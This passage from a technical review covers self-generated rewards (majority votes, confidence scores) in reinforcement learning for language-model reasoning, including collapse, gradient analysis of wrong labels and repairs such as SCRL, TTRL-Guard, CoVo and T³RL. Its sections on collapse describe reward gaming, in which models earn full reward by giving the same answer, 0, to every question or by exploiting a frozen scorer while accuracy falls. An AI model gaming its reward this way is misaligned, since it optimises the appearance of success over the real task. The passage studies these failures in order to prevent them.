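He and colleagues ran their main experiments on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, with DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems drawn mainly from a site for competition training. One run rewarded answers that matched the gold labels, and another rewarded answers that matched the majority of eight rollouts. They tested both on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, averaging over 32 solutions to each problem. Early on, the majority-vote run matched or exceeded the gold-label run on all three tests.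 Then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising.

They tried to prevent this by adjusting the training settings. When they split each batch of 64 questions into 64 updates, most updates used rollouts from an older version of the model, and the run collapsed within 20 steps. Low sampling temperatures, which make the model's outputs less varied, also made training unstable. A high temperature kept training stable for longer but lowered peak accuracy.

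Using more rollouts per question made the run collapse sooner, although a larger vote is safer when it is only used to choose an answer. With 32 rollouts the run collapsed within 180 steps and with 16 within 220, but with eight or fewer it stayed stable for a full pass through the data. More rollouts identify the model's most common answer more reliably, but they also strengthen the training push towards that answer. Even with the most stable combination of settings, the run collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data.

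*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* had reported the same pattern in 2025 with a larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. At each step the researchers sampled 32 rollouts for each of 16 questions. They updated the model with RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each rollout's reward with the average of the others. They trained on three sets of problems and tested on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC:

| Training set | Problems | Majority vote compared with gold labels |
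|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12,000 | Matched the peak, but collapsed when training went beyond two passes |
| AIME 1983–2023 | 919 | Matched the peak |
| DAPO | 17,398 | Peaked after 400–600 steps with about 75% of the gold-label run's final score, then fell |

At its peak, accuracy under majority-vote training was roughly double the base model's on all three training sets. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* attributes the earlier fall on DAPO to the difficulty of its problems, arguing that when problems are hard, becoming consistent is easier for a model than learning the mathematics.

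Agent0's gains may look steady because its executor trains for at most 120 steps in all and stops before its accuracy falls. Its weaker updates on ambiguous tasks could also delay the fall. However, step counts don't transfer well between systems, since R-Zero's accuracy had begun to decline by step 60.

### The same answer to every question

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on science problems and took each label from a vote among 16 samples. Performance improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps. The paper includes examples of what a collapsed model writes.

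In one problem the researchers examined at step 846, the model had to calculate how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water to reach a given concentration. Its reasoning arrived at the correct amount, 68.4 grams, but its final answer was 0. In another problem, the model derived the correct formula for the top speed of a wheel that a constant torque drives against friction, but again answered 0. All the rollouts gave this answer, so each earned the full reward of 1.

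Fang and colleagues had seen the same behaviour in SeRL when they removed its filter. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* points out that a policy that gives an identical response to every question is optimal under a majority-vote reward. A model that reliably solved every problem would get the same reward, but learning to write 0 for every question is far easier than learning to solve 17,000 competition problems.

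The model probably reaches this state because it uses the same weights for every problem. Suppose that 0 is the majority answer on a few hard problems. Training makes 0 more probable on those problems and slightly more probable on others. On a problem where 30% of the samples give the correct answer and 25% give 0, a small shift is enough to make 0 win the vote. Training then rewards 0 on that problem too, which makes 0 still more probable on all the others. This account is an inference, but it explains how accuracy can fall far below that of the first majority vote.

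The reasoning before the constant answer doesn't have to make sense. In the Qwen2.5-Math-7B runs, the collapsed model wrote essentially random text followed by a final answer that hardly depended on the question. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) reports a similar state on multiple-choice questions, in which the most likely answer was the same letter for every question and accuracy was 0.12.

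Some models take longer to collapse. Of those Rahman and colleagues trained with majority voting, only the mathematics-specialised Qwen models improved without collapsing. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at mathematics as its reward rose. They attribute the difference to faithfulness, meaning that the written reasoning supports the final answer. To test this, they took the base version of the same Llama model and, before reinforcement learning, fine-tuned one copy on 43,500 problems with full reasoning traces and another on the same problems with only the final solutions. Majority-vote training then improved the first copy but not the second. The gains were largest when they had also trained the model on an extra 52 billion tokens of mathematical text.

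### Confidence in place of votes

Agreement between samples is one of several rewards that a model can produce from its own output. Others use the model's confidence, which it expresses as a probability for every possible next token. For a response y with |y| tokens, let $\pi_t$ be the model's probability distribution at position t and U the uniform distribution, which treats all tokens as equally likely. He and colleagues compared the majority vote with four confidence rewards:

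$$\text{self-certainty} = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}(U\,\|\,\pi_t) \qquad \text{token-level entropy reward} = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t H(\pi_t)$$

$$\text{trajectory-level entropy reward} = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \log \pi_t(y_t) \qquad \text{probability} = \prod_t \pi_t(y_t)$$

Here H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. All four rewards are high when the model is sure of its next word, but they led to different failures in training on DAPO-17k:

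| Reward | What earns a high score | How training failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | A final answer that matches the vote | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token distributions far from uniform | Slow decline |
| Token-level entropy | Little uncertainty at each position | Repetitive text |
| Trajectory-level entropy | Probable tokens, on average | Repetitive text |
| Probability | A probable response as a whole | Very short answers |

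The formulas explain the last three rows. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token response has a probability of about 0.35 and a hundred-token response less than 0.00003, so the product favours short answers. The two entropy rewards average over the response, which removes the advantage of short answers but favours repetition. Once a phrase has appeared several times, its next repetition is almost certain, so each repetition improves the average.

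Self-certainty looks safer in this comparison because it didn't collapse within one pass through the data. But when Rahman and colleagues used self-certainty as the reward, performance collapsed in every setting they tried. Even with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics, where majority voting remained stable, it collapsed after about 200 steps. Calculating the reward with a frozen copy of the model doesn't necessarily help. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on faulty rewards, describes an experiment in which training exploited a frozen self-certainty scorer by about step 100, whereas a scorer that changed with the model lasted for 150 steps.

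Self-generated rewards do better when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. He and colleagues tested this with Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. The model used a prompt with instructions for checking the arithmetic to grade its own solutions, and its verdict was the reward. The rewards became less accurate around step 200, then recovered, while the share of puzzles solved kept rising. However, the untuned 1.7-billion-parameter model succeeded with only one of the two checking prompts, so the result depended on the model's ability to follow the instructions.

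### Single problems and small training sets

Sharpening should mostly strengthen whatever the model already prefers. To test this, He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 MATH-500 problems, one problem per run, for 100 passes each. They used the trajectory-level entropy reward and tracked the model's answer under greedy decoding. In 22 runs the answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model became more confident in it. In two runs it changed from wrong to right, and in one from right to wrong. The outcome depended largely on whether the rollout with the highest reward was usually correct.

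They then took six problems on which the highest-reward rollout was mostly wrong, trained on each separately, and tested the model on two other problems. Although training reinforced errors, the model's answers to both test problems changed from wrong to right. This result is weakened by the choice of test problems. The model's answers to the same two had also become correct in the earlier runs, so it may already have been close to solving them.

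Training on small sets also avoided the collapse. The researchers drew subsets of 32 to 16,384 problems from DAPO-17k and trained on each for 600 steps with the majority-vote reward. With 32 or 128 problems, performance remained stable. With 512 or more, the reward rose while accuracy fell. Repeated runs with different random seeds showed the same difference between 32 and 512 problems. Test-time training on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 was also stable, and it improved accuracy on both AMC 2023 and AIME 2024.

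He and colleagues suggest that the model can fit a few dozen problems with small, local changes, while a large set forces it to change its general behaviour. They support this with the KL divergence from the original model, which reached only 0.057 after 600 steps on 32 problems and about twice that on 512.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* offers an explanation that fits how advantages work. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the model soon reaches a stable answer to each. When all the rollouts agree, their advantages are zero, so training stops changing the model before it learns to give the same answer to every problem. A large training set keeps supplying questions on which the rollouts still disagree, and giving the same answer to all of them gains an advantage.

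Training can remain stable even when the labels are wrong. In another experiment, He and colleagues selected 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 steps, none of the pseudo-labels was correct, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 had improved. The improvement can't have come from learning those answers. It may have come from changes in output format, which earlier researchers credited for much of the initial gain from such rewards.

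### Holding the labels still and choosing easier questions

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* tested two ways to prolong training on DAPO. The first took all the pseudo-labels from the original model and kept them fixed. This made training much more stable, with accuracy comparable to training with fresh votes. Giving the same answer to every problem is no longer a reliable way to earn reward, because an answer of 0 is rewarded only where the original model had voted for 0. Agent0 gets some of this protection by keeping its labels fixed within an iteration, although it takes new votes for the next one.

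The other approach trained only on the easiest third of the problems. The researchers chose these either by the base model's accuracy, which requires gold labels, or by the size of its majority, which doesn't. Both versions avoided the collapse for three passes through the selected problems and reached accuracy similar to that of gold-label training on the full set. Agent0's filter does nearly the opposite and discards the tasks with the largest majorities. A model can learn the most from the questions on which a vote is least reliable.

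Neither approach identifies the majority answers that are wrong.

### How long a model lasts as a measure of its quality

He and colleagues define the model collapse step as the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. Reward accuracy is the share of individual rewards that match what the gold label would have given. When it is near zero, almost every rollout earns a reward for a wrong answer.

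Across seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, those that took longer to collapse under majority-vote training also gained more from training with gold labels. With settings chosen to speed up the collapse, the models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps, in mostly the same order. These faster runs could help a developer choose which model to train. All seven together took about 1.2 billion tokens, compared with 6.7 billion to train all the models on gold labels. However, the correlation is based on only seven models and a 30-problem benchmark (AIME 2024).

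As defined, the measure needs gold labels, although the paper lists it as needing none. Training doesn't use them, but they are needed to calculate reward accuracy and so to tell when it has fallen below 1%.

Larger models didn't take longer to collapse. Qwen3-4B-Base collapsed sooner than the 1.7B version, and an 8B model derived from Llama collapsed about 40 steps before its 3B counterpart. Prior fine-tuning helped more than size. Qwen2.5-1.5B's reward accuracy fell almost to zero by step 200, but a Qwen model of similar size that had been fine-tuned on reasoning traces kept its reward accuracy above 0.8.

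### Why the reward curve can't reveal the fall

When the majority vote and the rewards come from the same rollouts, the average reward on a question equals its self-consistency. If six of eight rollouts agree, those six get a reward of 1 and the other two get 0, for an average of 0.75. The reward curve therefore measures agreement. It would rise from 0.40 to 0.93 on both questions A and B above, even though accuracy went up on one and down on the other.

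In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how agreement and accuracy diverge by training Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024, once with majority votes and once with gold labels. Agreement, the share of rollouts that gave the most common answer, rose much faster with majority votes. Once it had reached its ceiling, accuracy also levelled off, at around step 125. Accuracy rose from 7.5% before training to 22.1% with votes and 62.7% with gold labels. The gold-label run trained on the answers to the test questions, so 62.7% is a generous comparison, but it shows how much the model could still have improved when its votes had become nearly unanimous.

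The problem does show up in reward accuracy, the share of rollouts that get the same reward the gold label would give them. Suppose three of eight rollouts agree on a wrong answer and the other five give different wrong answers. The gold label would give all eight a reward of 0, so the five zeros are correct and reward accuracy is 5/8. If all eight later agree on the wrong answer, reward accuracy is zero, although the pseudo-label is no worse than before. This is one reason wrong labels can do little damage early in training. Another is that their errors may lack a common direction, which is the subject of *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026). *Checking the Checkers* describes a majority-vote run in which reward accuracy fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within roughly 260 steps while the reward rose. In another study, the accuracy of the rollouts themselves fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, also while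 the reward rose.

Some warning signs require no gold labels, but none is dependable. In the Qwen2.5-Math-7B run on DAPO, both the reward and the KL divergence from the base model jumped just as accuracy on the test sets began to fall. Such a jump is a good reason to stop and inspect the run, but it gives no advance warning. A fixed limit on the divergence would be hard to choose, because the divergence was only about twice as large in the 512-problem run that collapsed as in the 32-problem run that didn't. Entropy is also unreliable, since it fell quickly in the majority-vote training of Qwen3-1.7B-Base but was very high in the random text from the collapsed 7B model. Counting how often the same final answer wins the majority vote on unrelated questions would expose a model that always writes 0, but not one that has settled on a different wrong answer to each question.

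The most dependable check was accuracy on questions held out of training. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* set aside 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems with gold labels, and chose the stopping point by accuracy on them. At that point, accuracy on the other test sets was also close to its peak. A set this small is enough to catch a collapse but not a slow decline, because with one answer per problem and a true accuracy of 40%, measured accuracy has a standard error of nearly four percentage points. Averaging several answers per problem reduces part of that error, and a larger labelled set reduces the rest.

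## When wrong majority answers cancel out, and what repairs can do

TTRL's accuracy on AMC ended well above that of its first majority vote, and He and colleagues improved a model's test scores by training it on 32 problems whose labels were all wrong. If a model learned each question separately, a wrong majority answer could only do harm, because training would reinforce it and nothing would correct it.

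In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Dylan Wilson, Chengsong Huang and Jiaxin Huang explain such results by looking at the whole batch of questions, or prompts, used for each update. Training changes the weights once per batch, so a wrong label matters only as much as it changes the total update. Wrong labels that push the model in unrelated directions mostly cancel out, while correct labels push partly in the same direction and add up. This is the best case for using agreement as a reward, because it doesn't require the majority to be right most of the time.

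### What a wrong label adds to an update

The gradient for a prompt is a list of numbers, one per weight, that gives the direction in which to change the weights so that rewarded attempts become more probable. The batch update adds up the gradients of all the prompts. A majority-vote reward and a gold reward are identical wherever the majority answer is right, so the two updates differ only because of prompts with a wrong majority answer. Wilson and colleagues split the majority-vote update into two parts:

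$$G_{\text{mv}} = (1-\beta)\,G_{\text{gold}} + E_{\perp}$$

The number β is the shrinkage, the fraction of the gold update that majority voting fails to deliver. The vector $E_\perp$ is the misdirection, which lies at right angles to the gold update. Shrinkage acts much like a smaller learning rate, so it slows training without turning it. Misdirection does turn it. If $R_\perp$ is the length of the misdirection divided by the length of the gold update, the cosine between the two updates is

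$$\cos(G_{\text{mv}}, G_{\text{gold}}) = \frac{1-\beta}{\sqrt{(1-\beta)^2 + R_\perp^2}}$$

A cosine of 1 means the updates point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

The size of the misdirection depends on error coherence, which is how far the errors from wrong labels push the model in a common direction across prompts. Let ε be the share of the B prompts that have a wrong majority answer, and let $\rho_e$ be the average alignment between the misdirected parts of any two of them. Let $\rho_g$ be the same average for the gold gradients, and $s_e$ and $s_g$ the typical lengths of the two kinds of vector. Then

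$$R_\perp^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}$$

The formula follows from how vectors add. The sum of B unrelated vectors grows like the square root of B, as in a random walk, whereas vectors with a shared component eventually grow in proportion to B. Suppose 40% of the majority answers are wrong, the errors are as long as the gold gradients, and $\rho_g$ is 0.02:

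| Prompts in the batch | Misdirection if errors are unrelated ($\rho_e$ = 0) | Misdirection if errors are as coherent as the gold gradients ($\rho_e$ = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| 256 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| 1,024 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.40 |

Unrelated errors vanish in a large enough batch, whatever the error rate. Coherent errors leave a floor that no batch size removes.

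Random mistakes do the least harm. If each gold reward is independently reversed with probability ε, the expected update is (1 − 2ε) times the gold update, so it points in the same direction as long as ε is below one half. With 30% of the rewards reversed, the expected update is 40% of the gold update.

### How the updates compare in practice

The formula holds for any errors, so the argument depends on how coherent a real model's errors are. Wilson and colleagues stored a compressed gradient for every response, so they could use the same samples to calculate the update under any reward.

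Two gold updates on different prompts agree only partly, because most of a prompt's gradient is specific to that prompt. The researchers used this agreement as a ceiling. They split the prompts into halves and compared updates across the halves: gold with gold (Y), majority vote with gold (X), and majority vote with majority vote (Z). The ratio $X/\sqrt{YZ}$ estimates the cosine between majority-vote and gold updates with unlimited prompts.

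On Qwen3-4B-Base, agreement was 0.606 between gold and gold and 0.600 between majority vote and gold, which gives an estimated cosine of 0.999. Across five untrained Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the estimates ranged from 0.997 to 1.013. They can exceed 1, the maximum for a true cosine, because they are ratios of noisy estimates. Precision varied, and for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct the 95% interval reached down to 0.92, an angle of about 23 degrees.

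A wrong label had little influence even on its own prompt. In batches of 64 to 128, a prompt's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that prompt. In the first training batch, Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer was wrong on 76 prompts. The researchers calculated that the majority-vote update would still raise the expected gold reward on 82% of them, almost entirely because of the other prompts in the batch.

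The errors also had no common direction across prompts. Where the majority was wrong, gold gradients from different prompts had an average cosine similarity of 0.0066, while the errors averaged 0.0002, no higher than with random rewards.

A further experiment on Qwen3-1.7B-Base tested whether the error rate or the error structure matters more by corrupting gold labels in two ways. One was random. The other applied the same rule to every prompt, reversing the rewards of the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones.

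| Reward | Rewards that differ from gold | Estimated cosine with the gold update |
|---|---|---|
| Gold, about 20% reversed at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Gold, about 20% reversed by length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Gold, about 30% reversed by length | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Learned reward model | Not applicable | 0.98 |
| Self-certainty, controlled for length | Not applicable | 0.97 |
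| Response length alone | Not applicable | −0.42 |

The most convincing result in the paper is that the same number of mistakes was harmless in one case and ruinous in the other. The figure for majority vote is a weaker test, because only 7.5% of its rewards were wrong. A batch from later in training was a harder test, since Qwen3-4B-Base had a wrong majority on 81 of the 165 prompts compared. The cosine between the two updates on that batch was still 0.97.

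These comparisons leave out prompts on which the responses were all right or all wrong (92 of 256 for Qwen3-4B-Base), because a gold reward produces no gradient there. A majority vote does produce one when the wrong responses differ from each other. Restoring the omitted prompts for Qwen3-4B-Base barely changed the estimated cosine with unlimited prompts, which was 0.985, but raised the misdirection in the batch from 0.43 to 0.75. A real batch includes such prompts, so it departs further from the gold direction than these comparisons show.

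### From one update to a training run

Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base from the same starting point with each reward, using the same prompts in the same order. They tested it on the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500. Before training, the majority answer among 64 samples was wrong on 66 of these problems. After 20 steps of majority-vote training, it was right on 13 of the 66, whereas resampling alone would have corrected about five. Only three of the 68 majority answers that had been right became wrong. Almost none of the test problems appeared in the training data, so the improvement must have come mostly from what the model learned on other problems.

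Gold labels nevertheless produced a better model. On all of MATH-500, single-answer accuracy rose by 23.7 percentage points with majority-vote training and 26.2 with gold labels. Majority-vote accuracy over 64 samples rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote training and to 84.5% with gold labels. Majority-vote training thus achieved about 90% of the gold-label gain on single answers but about a quarter of the gain on votes, which means that much of its effect was sharpening, or making the model give its existing majority answers more often.

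Larger batches didn't clearly help. With 512 prompts per step instead of 256, the majority-vote run still scored below the gold-label run at step 10, but the uncertainty was large enough that there may have been no real difference.

Two runs can drift apart even if their updates nearly agree at every step. The cosine compares the two rewards on responses from a single model, but after the first update the runs have slightly different models, each learning from its own responses. Small errors can also accumulate. In the majority-vote run, the researchers found an average cosine of 0.030 between the errors at steps 3 to 11, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for gold gradients. The accumulated error grew roughly as the number of steps to the power 0.594. When they randomly reversed the direction of each step's error, the power was 0.540, so the errors accumulated slightly faster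 than a random walk.

Judging by the early measurements, this small common component would not explain why long runs collapse. If the cosine between errors stayed at 0.030 for 1,000 steps, errors of equal length would add up to about 176 times the length of one, while gold gradients with a cosine of 0.400 would add up to about 633 times. Each error was also shorter than the gold update, so the accumulated error would stay below a fifth of the accumulated gold signal.

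A run therefore probably collapses only if its errors become more alike. The constant answer of 0 in the previous section would be an example, because the wrong labels on different problems would then reward the same behaviour instead of cancelling out. This would explain how a run can collapse after nearly correct early updates, but it remains a conjecture. The longest run in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* lasted 26 steps, while the collapses on large training sets usually took hundreds. Entropy did rise sharply after step 15 in the majority-vote run, but the researchers did not analyse this.

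They also tested whether labels go out of date. At step 20, they relabelled the trained model's responses with the original model's majority answers. These were correct on 33% of prompts, compared with 35% for the current model's answers, but they produced only 63% of the gold component of the update, while the current model's answers produced 98%. Fixed labels make training more stable, but they probably also weaken its updates, including the updates in Agent0.

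### Errors that many questions share

Misconceptions are dangerous because they produce the same error on many questions. A model that forgets the diagonal of a cell in the earlier problem about points in a square will make the same mistake on other packing problems. Each wrong label rewards the same faulty step, so the effects of wrong labels add up just as those of correct labels do. Wilson and colleagues therefore expect gold labels to be most valuable in fields with widespread misconceptions. They measured errors only on mathematics problems, where the errors were unrelated, so their evidence for the danger comes from the artificial length rule.

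A system that writes its own questions may be especially exposed to this problem. If a misconception reliably splits the executor's votes in Agent0, training will favour more tasks that trigger that misconception. Yang and colleagues warn more generally in their survey that policies, task generators and evaluators may adapt to one another while performance on independent criteria declines.

A preference for a style of response is dangerous for the same reason, since length or a confident tone can influence the reward on every prompt. Its effect depends on the size, direction and coherence of the shared error. The learned reward model in the table had more coherent errors than the pure length reward (0.054 against 0.014), yet its update stayed close to gold while the length reward's update pointed away from it. A cosine of 0.98 is an angle of about 11 degrees, which is small for one update,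 but a preference that recurs at every step keeps shifting the model in the same direction. Rubric judges also face this problem.

### Rejecting weak majorities

GRPO pushes hardest where a majority is weakest. If a share f of the attempts earns a reward of 1, each of those attempts gets an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}$$

which is 0.65 when 70% agree and 1.73 when only 25% do. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What If Consensus Lies?*, address this with a method called SCRL. It accepts a majority answer as a label only if at least 37.5% of the attempts gave it and it leads the second most common answer by more than 12.5 percentage points. Otherwise no answer gets a positive label. SCRL also penalises an answer that fewer than 12.5% of the attempts gave, provided that the model was more uncertain than average while writing those attempts. The second condition is there to spare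 correct answers that happen to be rare.

On the square problem, five attempts answered 17, three answered 25 and two answered 37. SCRL would still train the model on the wrong answer, 17, because it has 50% of the votes and leads by 20 percentage points. SCRL would withhold the label if the votes were split four, three and three.

Filtering helped most on hard problems. With voting among 32 samples, Qwen2.5-3B scored 8.4% on AIME 2025 after training with SCRL and 2.6% after ordinary majority-vote training. When Yan and colleagues removed the filter on majorities, the score fell to 3.9%. When they removed the penalties instead, it fell to 1.2%, below the untrained model's 1.9%. If weak majorities earn no reward, the model apparently needs another signal to learn from. Labels that mark answers as wrong can provide one, and in Yan and colleagues' tests on AMC, those labels were almost always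 correct.

The filter can also reject useful majorities. On Minerva, a set of science problems that require calculation, Qwen2.5-3B scored 29.5% with SCRL but 31.6% with ordinary voting. Yan and colleagues suggest that differences in rounding and notation split the correct answer into several apparent answers, none of which had enough votes. With the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B, SCRL did better, reaching 41.6%, while ordinary voting peaked at 14.5% before performance deteriorated.

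### Keeping correct minority answers alive

In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) followed individual MATH-500 problems to see when the correct answer disappears. On problems that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered badly by the end of training, the correct answer won about 58% of the votes early on but almost none by the last third.

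One proposed warning sign is the flip rate, the share of recent steps at which the majority answer to a problem changed. It rose while answers were competing and fell as one of them took over, before accuracy visibly dropped. Calculating it requires no gold labels. However, the flip rate also falls when the correct answer takes over, so a fall alone can't show whether the model is learning the correct answer or losing it.

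Their method, TTRL-Guard, uses the flip rate in three ways. While the majority answer is unstable, it reduces the reward and also gives a small reward to any minority answer with at least a quarter of the votes. Later, it skips some updates on problems that were once contested but have settled on one answer with high agreement. On the square problem, the correct answer, 25, has three of the ten votes, so it would receive the small reward while the majority was unstable. TTRL-Guard can thus reward a correct minority answer, but it has no way to prefer that answer over a wrong one with as many votes.

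Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 45.5% accuracy over four mathematics tests when trained with TTRL-Guard, compared with 42.3% with ordinary majority-vote training. The Llama model averaged 29.2%, compared with 24.1%. The method works best on problems that a model initially solves 30% to 70% of the time. Lin and colleagues warn that settings chosen for one dataset can reduce accuracy on another, which is a problem for a method meant for data without labels.

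With TTRL-Guard, the Llama model reportedly got worse on 28.0% of problems, down from 60.2%. This result is hard to interpret because the paper's other figures don't seem to fit together. Elsewhere, the paper gives the share without TTRL-Guard as 53.8% on MATH-500, with an average loss of 63 percentage points on each of those problems and almost no problems newly learned. Those figures imply that overall accuracy fell by about 34 points, yet the reported accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. The measurements may come from different stages of training or different sampling settings, so the gains in test accuracy are better evidence for the method.

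The loss of correct answers in TTRL-Guard's experiments may be compatible with the 13 repaired and three broken majorities in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, because TTRL-Guard's models train repeatedly on a fixed set of problems, whereas the 134 test problems were not used in training. Repeated training can entrench a wrong answer to one problem while the model improves on others. Wilson and colleagues also expect errors to accumulate when prompts are repeated.

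### Other wordings and the path to an answer

Two other repairs get more information from the model before assigning rewards. Co-Reward, a method from 2025, has the model answer the original question and a rephrased version, and uses the majority answer to each as the label for the other. This can expose an answer that depends on how the question is worded, but not a misconception that persists across both versions, as forgetting the diagonal of a cell probably would.

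Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, examine the reasoning that precedes the answer. Their method, CoVo, pauses each attempt after every step and calculates the probability the model assigns to each final answer that its attempts produced. They define consistency as the share of these pauses at which the attempt's own final answer is the most probable. Volatility is the position of the last pause at which another answer was more probable, divided by the number of pauses. If an attempt has five pauses, numbered 0 to 4, and its own answer is the most probable at only the last three, its consistency is 0.6 and its volatility is 0.2.

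The two measures clearly separated right answers from wrong ones. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, correct responses had an average consistency of 0.82 and incorrect ones 0.24. CoVo averages the reward over all attempts that reached the same answer, so an answer doesn't get a higher reward just because more attempts gave it. On the square problem, three steady attempts that answered 25 could get a higher reward than five wavering attempts that answered 17.

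The way CoVo combines the measures weakens the role of volatility. It represents each attempt as an arrow whose length is the consistency and whose angle is the volatility, adds the arrows for each answer, and divides the length of the sum by the number of attempts:

$$r = \frac{1}{G}\left\|\sum_{i=1}^{G} \text{Con}_i\,\bigl(\cos \text{Vol}_i,\ \sin \text{Vol}_i\bigr)\right\|$$

For a single attempt, this reward equals the consistency, regardless of volatility. With several attempts, volatility lowers the reward only if it differs between attempts. CoVo adds a reward for exploring less probable reasoning.

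Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 68.2% on MATH-500 after training on mathematics problems with CoVo and 67.8% after training with majority voting, neither of which uses labels. It scored 67.4% with GRPO and gold labels. CoVo's lead over majority voting is two problems out of 500. The stronger evidence for CoVo is that its rewards remained accurate during training, while those from majority voting deteriorated. But reasoning that follows the same misconception from the first step to the last will score well on both of CoVo's measures, so the method is less suited to catching confident mistakes than to catching confused reasoning.

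### Adding a tool's verdict to the vote

The repairs so far rely on the model's own outputs. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* introduces T³RL, which also uses the results of running code. A second language model turns each attempt into a short Python program, runs it, and compares the output with the attempt's final answer. An attempt that passes gets five votes, and any other attempt gets one. The answer with the most votes becomes the label.

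On the square problem, one verified attempt that answers 25 would change the label, because 25 would then have seven votes and 17 would have five. But a program that only repeats an attempt's arithmetic would also verify 17, and one such attempt would raise 17 to nine votes. The check therefore helps only if the program tests the solution against the problem.

With this weighting, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 20.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 15.8% for ordinary majority-vote training. The same checker without code execution reached 18.3%, so part of the gain came from having a second model check the work. When the model checked its own work with code execution, it scored only 16.7%. For two other models, checking their own work was almost as good as using the separate checker.

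The checker judged 73.2% of the attempts correctly, but it passed only 51.5% of the correct attempts, and only 39.4% of those it passed were right. Together, these figures imply that about 21% of all attempts were right, so a checker that rejected everything would have been correct about 79% of the time. The checker was still useful, because an attempt that passed was almost twice as likely to be right as an average one. Its errors also explain why giving verified attempts extra votes worked better than discarding the rest. With a much weaker checker, of half a billion parameters, the labels became less stable than under plain voting.

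It also matters when the tool is used. When the researchers let the model call the tool during its training attempts and voted on the results, it performed worse than with ordinary majority-vote training. They attribute this to the vote reinforcing errors in tool use as well as errors in reasoning. Agent0 also votes on attempts that use an interpreter, but its model improved on its own tests.

T³RL made the largest difference on logic puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth and others always lie. The untrained model solved 52.1% of the puzzles. Majority-vote training lowered this to 48.6%, while training with tool verification raised it to 78.5%. Here the checker translated the characters' statements into formal constraints, and a logic solver tested whether they could all hold. Because this tests answers against the puzzle itself, an answer that contradicts the statements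 fails however many attempts agree on it.

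## Measuring agreement when there is no single answer to match

A logic solver can test an answer because the puzzle determines which answers are correct. Much of the work people give agents has no such test. The same answer may be worded in many ways, or many different answers may be acceptable. In other tasks, the outcome becomes known only later, or people disagree about what counts as good. Researchers have adapted voting to such work by replacing exact matching with looser measures of similarity, but what we can infer from agreement depends on why the task has no single answer to match.

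### Why a task may have no answer to match

An agent at a command line can list files by date with `ls -ltr` or `ls -trl`, but exact matching counts these equivalent commands as different answers. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Self-Consistency Improves Language Model Agents*, found that five samples of a command produced no majority 86% of the time. Voting among ten samples raised the success rate of CodeLlama-34B, a Meta coding model, only from 27.1% to 28.7%. If a program could reliably merge equivalent commands, agreement could be measured here as it is in mathematics.

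If a customer asks a shopping agent for a waterproof jacket under $80, dozens of jackets may qualify, and the agent could choose a different one in each of ten attempts and be right every time. Agreement between attempts can still show whether the agent used the same price limit each time, but not which jacket to buy.

A fault in a coding agent's repair may surface months later. In scientific work, as Yu and colleagues point out, even the standards for evaluating a result may become clear only after long experimentation. In such cases, agreement shows how strongly the model predicts a certain outcome, and evaluators can record that prediction and score it once the outcome is known.

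People may also disagree about quality when they have all the evidence, as reviewers of an agent's research paper often do. In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review. If a model's samples agree that a paper is good, their agreement shows which standard the model applies by default, but it doesn't show whether reviewers should share that standard.

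Better text matching solves only the problem of wording. A research paper can raise all of these difficulties at once.

### Grouping answers by meaning

When only the wording varies, the obvious remedy is to merge answers with the same meaning before counting them. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, do this with a method called EMPO (entropy-minimized policy optimization). EMPO samples G responses to a question and compares their final answers, ignoring the reasoning. Two answers join the same cluster if each implies the other. Fixed text patterns decide this for mathematics, and a separate language model with 1.5 billion parameters decides it for other questions. Each response then earns its cluster's share of the samples as its reward:

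$$r_i = \frac{|c(i)|}{G}$$

Here |c(i)| is the number of responses in the same cluster as response i. GRPO turns these rewards into advantages in the usual way.

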